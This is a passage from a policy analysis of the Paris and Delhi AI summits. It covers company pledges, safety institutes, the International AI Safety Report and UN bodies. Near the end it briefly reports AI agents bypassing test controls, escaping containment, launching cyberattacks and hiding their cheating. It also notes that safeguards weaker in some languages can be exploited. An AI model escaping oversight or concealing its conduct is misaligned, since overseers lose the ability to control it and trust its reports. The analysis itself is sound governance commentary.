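The table is only weak evidence of which two companies refused to sign. Nine of the Seoul signatories are missing from the Asia Group's list, and at most two of them can be the unnamed signatories, so at least seven companies that accepted the Seoul commitments did not sign in Delhi. But some of them may not have been invited, and the two that refused may not have signed in Seoul either.

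The four Indian companies are a gain in one respect, because no Indian developer had signed the Seoul commitments. But the organisers missed an obvious opportunity. The four companies were ready to make public promises, and the organisers could have asked them to accept the Seoul commitments too. They could also have asked the companies without a safety framework to write one, and neither request would have needed a new text.

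### Are the Delhi pledges about safety?

Nolan described the two Delhi pledges under the heading "A pair of safety commitments", although neither mentions severe risk. The heading is easier to defend for the pledge on languages than for the one on usage data.

Ravindran, who counts job losses as a safety matter, wants the usage data because AI spreads faster in some sectors than in others, so a government needs figures from its own country before it judges what will happen to jobs there. The data could also show where people rely on AI too soon. If they showed hospitals using a model heavily for diagnosis, a health ministry would have good reason to check how often the model made mistakes.

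But aggregated figures are a poor way to find the most serious dangers. Very few people will ever try to make a pathogen with a chatbot, and they would not be noticeable in a table of how millions of people use it. The table also wouldn't show whether a model can deceive its developers. Companies look for those problems by monitoring individual conversations and running evaluations, but the first Delhi pledge doesn't require them to do either.

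The pledge on languages has a stronger claim to advancing safety. Developers do much of their safety training and testing in English, and safeguards that work in English may not work as well in other languages. In 2025 Singapore's safety institute led a joint test of two open-weight models, which anyone can download, in ten languages including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The testers found that the safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. Weak safeguards in one language endanger everyone, because people seeking harmful help can ask in whichever language works.

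Ordinary mistakes also matter. In an essay in Singh and colleagues' collection, Charukeshi Bhatt argues that a model with little training in a language may give a fluent answer based on reasoning from another language. Speakers who can't check the answer may not notice. She thinks the consequences could be especially serious for questions about farming or local law.

The Delhi pledge would address these dangers only if companies tested safety as well as quality. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) interprets it as a promise to extend safety testing to more languages. The Indian ministry describes it as a way to make AI more effective, with better performance for "diverse populations" and access to "high-quality AI experiences". A company could meet that description by making its model more fluent in Telugu without checking whether it still refuses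 dangerous requests in that language. Greater fluency might even make any harmful answers more useful.

The larger objection is that the pledges do not cover dangerous capabilities, risk thresholds or loss of control. Brakel's complaint about the declaration therefore applies equally to the companies' promises. DGA Group reports that people at side events in Delhi talked a great deal about biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but that political and business leaders largely avoided these subjects in public.

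In principle, the promise about languages that the seven big developers made in Delhi added to their Seoul commitments on severe risks rather than replacing them. But a summit is one of the few occasions when heads of government can publicly ask the heads of these companies what happened to their last set of promises. Modi shared the stage with Pichai, Altman and Amodei in the same month that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and the pledges they endorsed there did not mention the Seoul commitments.

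Russell thought it a good sign that there were any pledges at all, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements in which governments ensure their people's safety. That would depend on later summits, because the pledges themselves contain no step towards anything binding. Still, companies that get used to reporting at each summit may find it harder to object when governments ask for more important information.

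### Testing the tests

The pledge on languages will be worth much more if people outside the companies can check the results. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the pledge "a massive step forward" but warns that it could become a box-ticking exercise. The article draws on a meeting that four research and advocacy groups held at the Delhi summit.

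There are good reasons to worry about the quality of existing AI tests. A Microsoft Research survey found that some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Many tests are translated from English and can miss what local people need to know. For example, tuberculosis is much more common in India than in most of the West, so a translated set of American health questions may barely cover it, and a model could pass that test and still give an Indian patient bad advice.

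Bhatia and colleagues want local experts to help design the tests. They point to Samiksha, a set of evaluations that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with Indian community health workers. The workers knew which words patients use and how long patients want answers to be.

Bhatia and her co-authors also want researchers who are independent of the companies to run evaluations. Some companies already give researchers access, but they choose who gets it. Bhatia and her co-authors propose that companies promise not to threaten good-faith researchers with legal action or otherwise penalise them, much as software companies protect people who look for security flaws. They also want companies that test their own models to publish detailed results regularly and tell the communities they consulted what they have improved.

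These proposals would fix much of what is wrong with the pledge. If a company had to publish its results, it could not quietly ignore poor performance in Nepali, and independent testers could check safeguards even if the company had measured only fluency. The proposals would also fix much of what is wrong with the Seoul commitments, under which companies set their own thresholds and mostly judge for themselves whether they have crossed them.

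### What companies have delivered

The companies have until the Geneva summit in 2027 to publish their usage data, so none of them is late yet. Some had already published usage data before the Delhi summit. In February 2025, Anthropic began publishing its Economic Index, which uses anonymised conversations to show which jobs and tasks people use its models for. OpenAI released a large study of how people use ChatGPT that September. Both show that the first pledge is feasible, but neither was a result of the summit.

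On languages, The Asia Group reports that Anthropic announced work on locally relevant evaluations with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. Cohere's research arm launched open-weight models covering more than 70 languages. Only Anthropic's project is clearly the kind of testing the second pledge describes, because releasing a multilingual model does not show how well or how safely it works in each language.

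Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to keep the first pledge by doing little more than they already were. The four Indian developers are a better test of whether the Delhi commitments changed anything, particularly if they publish figures on how people use AI in languages the American companies have barely studied.

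## Which institutions and projects followed

Between summits, any progress on safety depends on permanent staff and money. The Bletchley and Seoul summits led to government safety institutes, an international network linking them, and the International AI Safety Report. These were already in place when the Paris and Delhi summits added their own projects, most of which have little to do with severe risks.

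### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first two safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and several other governments followed. The British and American institutes both changed their names within four months of the Paris summit.

In Britain the change was mostly in name. Kyle promised in the UK government's press release announcing it, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it opened a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

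The American change went deeper. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and look for covert, malicious behaviour in the AI systems of America's adversaries. That last instruction now looks too narrow, because the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 happened during tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported.

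By November 2026 the centre had been renamed a second time, with "Super Intelligence" (the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) replacing "AI". It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House wanted the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear politicians will alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope being closer to the president will bring it more money.

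Britain, by contrast, promised its institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). But money can't guarantee access to American models. Washington had asked US companies to withhold new models from the institute and dropped the request only that month, according to press reports cited in Linford's *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (2026). This supports Leicht's view that other governments have little power over frontier AI without American cooperation.

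Tejas Bharadwaj, in an essay in Singh and colleagues' collection, treats both new names as part of a shift in governments' approach to safety since Paris. Both name changes did come after Paris, but Trump's return to office explains the American one better than anything France did. The British government announced its name change so soon after the summit that it must have planned it earlier.

### The network of institutes

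The institutes' network dates from November 2024, six months after leaders backed the idea in Seoul. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name two months before the summit declaration dropped it too.

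The new name describes the work fairly. In July 2026 the members completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable, and carry out "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Suppose one tester gives a model a minute and no tools to find a flaw in a program, while another gives it a day and lets it run code. The first might report that the model is harmless and the second that it is dangerous. If both follow the same method, a government can rely on tests from another country's institute.

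Common methods would also help governments agree on the severe-risk thresholds they discussed in Seoul, since a threshold is of little use if two institutes measure the same ability differently. Governments would still have to decide what level of a dangerous ability is too high. The members plan to focus next on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to the British institute AISI's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

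The network owes little of this to Paris or Delhi. Its members met in San Diego and again in Seoul in July 2026, both times alongside a machine-learning conference. However, shortly before the Delhi summit they published some points of consensus on testing in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, and they planned to continue their discussions at the summit. NIST (2026), the American centre's parent body, said it would use those discussions to advocate for US interests as well as good measurement.

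Delhi's organisers missed a chance to enlarge the network. India had announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025, but in July 2026 the network still had only its ten founding members. Kenya is the only developing country among them, and China is not a member. If India had joined at the summit, it would have had a say in how the institutes test models in languages other than English, a subject its government cares about.

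France did a little better. Ten days before the Paris summit, it announced INESIA, which coordinates AI testing by several existing public bodies. INESIA now contributes to the network, most recently with advice for evaluators who lack time, computing power or staff. The advice is to work out first which decision a test will inform, and to start with light tests that show whether closer testing is worthwhile. The timing of the announcement suggests that hosting the summit led the French government to act sooner. If so, INESIA may be the Paris summit's most useful contribution to frontier safety, though it was not an official product of the summit.

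### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments asked for a shared scientific account of the risks of frontier AI, and Britain commissioned Bengio to lead the work. He presented an interim version in Seoul and the first full edition in Paris, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Because a yearly report goes out of date quickly, his team also issued shorter updates between editions, the second in November 2025.

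The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out on 3 February, two weeks before the Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). It covers malicious use, malfunctions (including possible loss of control) and wider effects such as disruption of the job market. The research institute IISD reports that the safety report recommends using several safeguards at once, and that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some risk-management practices into law.

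The report does not depend on the host of each summit. Its secretariat is split between the British institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. A host can offer the report an audience, and India gave Bengio a better one than France had.

The report lost an important supporter between the two summits. The US is not on IISD's list of countries with an adviser, and Bengio confirmed that Washington had declined to back the 2026 edition, which describes severe risks in detail. Less than three weeks after that edition was published, the US endorsed the Delhi declaration, which describes none. Washington may have declined for reasons unrelated to the report's contents, but its decision to endorse only the declaration strengthens Kak's reading of the American signature and weakens Brookings'.

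### What Paris and Delhi added

| Summit | Initiative | Run by | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Current AI | An independent partnership | Began with $400 million in pledges |
| Paris | Energy and AI Observatory | International Energy Agency | Online since April 2025 |
| Paris | Reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima Process | OECD | 20 organisations reported in the first round |
| Delhi | Trusted AI Commons | Host in India | Not yet announced in June 2026, and short of money |
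| Delhi | Guidance note on AI governance | No permanent body | 22 countries endorsed it |
| Delhi | Global South Research Network for Trustworthy AI | Research institutes and civil society groups | Launched at the summit, without government backing |

Current AI, the public-interest platform announced in Paris, has by far the most money of these projects. Its founders hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years for open datasets, tools and other AI resources that companies have little reason to provide. Better public datasets could help independent researchers test models, but the platform mainly aims to widen access to these resources. The energy observatory tracks how much electricity AI uses and is not directly relevant to safety as defined here.

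The OECD's reporting framework is much more relevant. Participating companies answer a standard set of questions about how they identify risks, test their models, protect them from theft and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Readers can compare the answers and see that one company describes its tests in detail while another offers generalities. Safety frameworks are harder to compare because each company organises its own as it likes. But companies describe their own conduct to the OECD, and no outside auditor checks what they report.

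Paris also deserves only part of the credit for the reporting framework. The G7 had started the Hiroshima Process in 2023 and commissioned the framework before France's summit, which mainly provided an occasion to launch it.

Ravindran told Singh that Delhi's Trusted AI Commons would make tests for AI systems easier to find. A health ministry that wants to use a chatbot in rural clinics, for example, may have no suitable test for it, even though researchers in another developing country have already built one. The OECD has agreed to list its resources too. Ravindran hopes that gaps in the collection will eventually show researchers what to build next.

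In June 2026 Ravindran said that the Commons had not received enough money to develop anything itself and would begin as a repository for other people's work. He understood that India would host it. His team had begun collecting material but had not yet announced it publicly. He also said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had supported the idea, though none of them seems to have given enough money to pay for development. By comparison, Singh and colleagues count more than $200 billion in AI investment announced at the summit.

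The guidance note is less ambitious by design. It lists issues that a national AI policy should address, including regulation, training for officials and access to computing power. Ravindran's group took some ideas from India's guidelines, such as voluntary commitments and ways to report AI incidents. He said that almost none of the 22 countries would have endorsed a prescriptive text. A government could endorse the note without changing anything, but a small government writing its first AI policy could use it as a checklist and might set up incident reporting as a result.

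The research network was an unofficial product of the summit. Its members work on trust and safety, mainly in the Global South. The network has the IndiaAI Mission's approval but no state funding. It could find failures that laboratories in California or London would overlook, but so far there is little evidence to judge it by.

Delhi also produced a document on AI and child safety, according to Organiser's *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026). Brakel's complaint that child safety was missing from the official outcome is therefore fair about the declaration but not about the summit as a whole. None of Delhi's products deals mainly with catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The same is true of Paris's products, apart from the OECD framework, which covers these risks only as part of companies' general risk management.

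### The United Nations and Geneva

The UN has built a parallel process. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, including Ravindran. They serve as individuals, not government representatives, and assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities. Governments discuss that evidence at a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's scope is wider than that of Bengio's report, but its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

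Neither summit deserves much credit for the panel or the dialogue. UN members agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, five months before Paris. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025 and appointed the panel's members in February 2026, over American objections.

The panel has already issued a *Preliminary Report*. In September 2026 the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after AI agents bypassed controls during a test, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). The warning was far more direct about loss of control than anything governments said at Paris or Delhi.

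Switzerland, the next host, has ties to the older safety work. It endorsed the Bletchley declaration and has an adviser on Bengio's report, although it is not in the institutes' network. Paris's organisers were able to drop the Seoul thresholds, and a Swiss government would have about as much freedom to restore them. This suggests that Delhi's focus on development could be reversed in Geneva, although Nidhi Singh thinks it will be "difficult to walk back".

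### The problem of attribution

The most forceful action on frontier AI in 2026 came from outside the summits, when the European Commission gained powers in August to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission had proposed the underlying law, the AI Act, in 2021, and it came into force in 2024, so neither Paris nor Delhi can have been the cause. A link to Seoul is plausible, because under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers of the most capable models are expected to adopt safety frameworks much like the ones companies promised there.

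The White House accord of September 2026 is harder to attribute to the Delhi summit because it came seven months later. Six frontier developers joined it, and Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry it out. The director of national intelligence may let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The accord is voluntary, and the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The administration has not explained how it will monitor what the companies do. Its framework for testing frontier models, finalised in August, was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

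Nothing in the public record connects the accord to Delhi. The accord is consistent with Brookings' hope that the American signature showed openness to voluntary cooperation, but the US delegation had gone to Delhi to argue against policies built on "speculative risks". AI incidents between the summit and the accord are enough to explain it. According to ABC News, the accord came after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September, Bengio described agents that escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and hid their cheating. Six days later, Trump met AI leaders at the White House.

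The summer of 2026 was a modest test of the argument, made by the governance expert quoted by Transformer, that the summits are valuable because they are available when a crisis comes. The summits did not do well, because Delhi was over and Geneva was months away. The White House therefore dealt with the companies directly, and Bengio took his warning to the Security Council. Permanent bodies could respond at once, as the UN panel did with its warning, and Britain already had an institute whose budget it could increase.

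A worse emergency might still need a summit. The US and China would both have to take part. China is outside the institutes' network and the US has withdrawn its support from Bengio's report, but both endorsed the Delhi declaration. The UN Security Council has both as permanent members and can meet within hours, but it doesn't include the heads of AI companies, who do attend summits. A government trying to stop a dangerous model from spreading would need to reach those company heads quickly.
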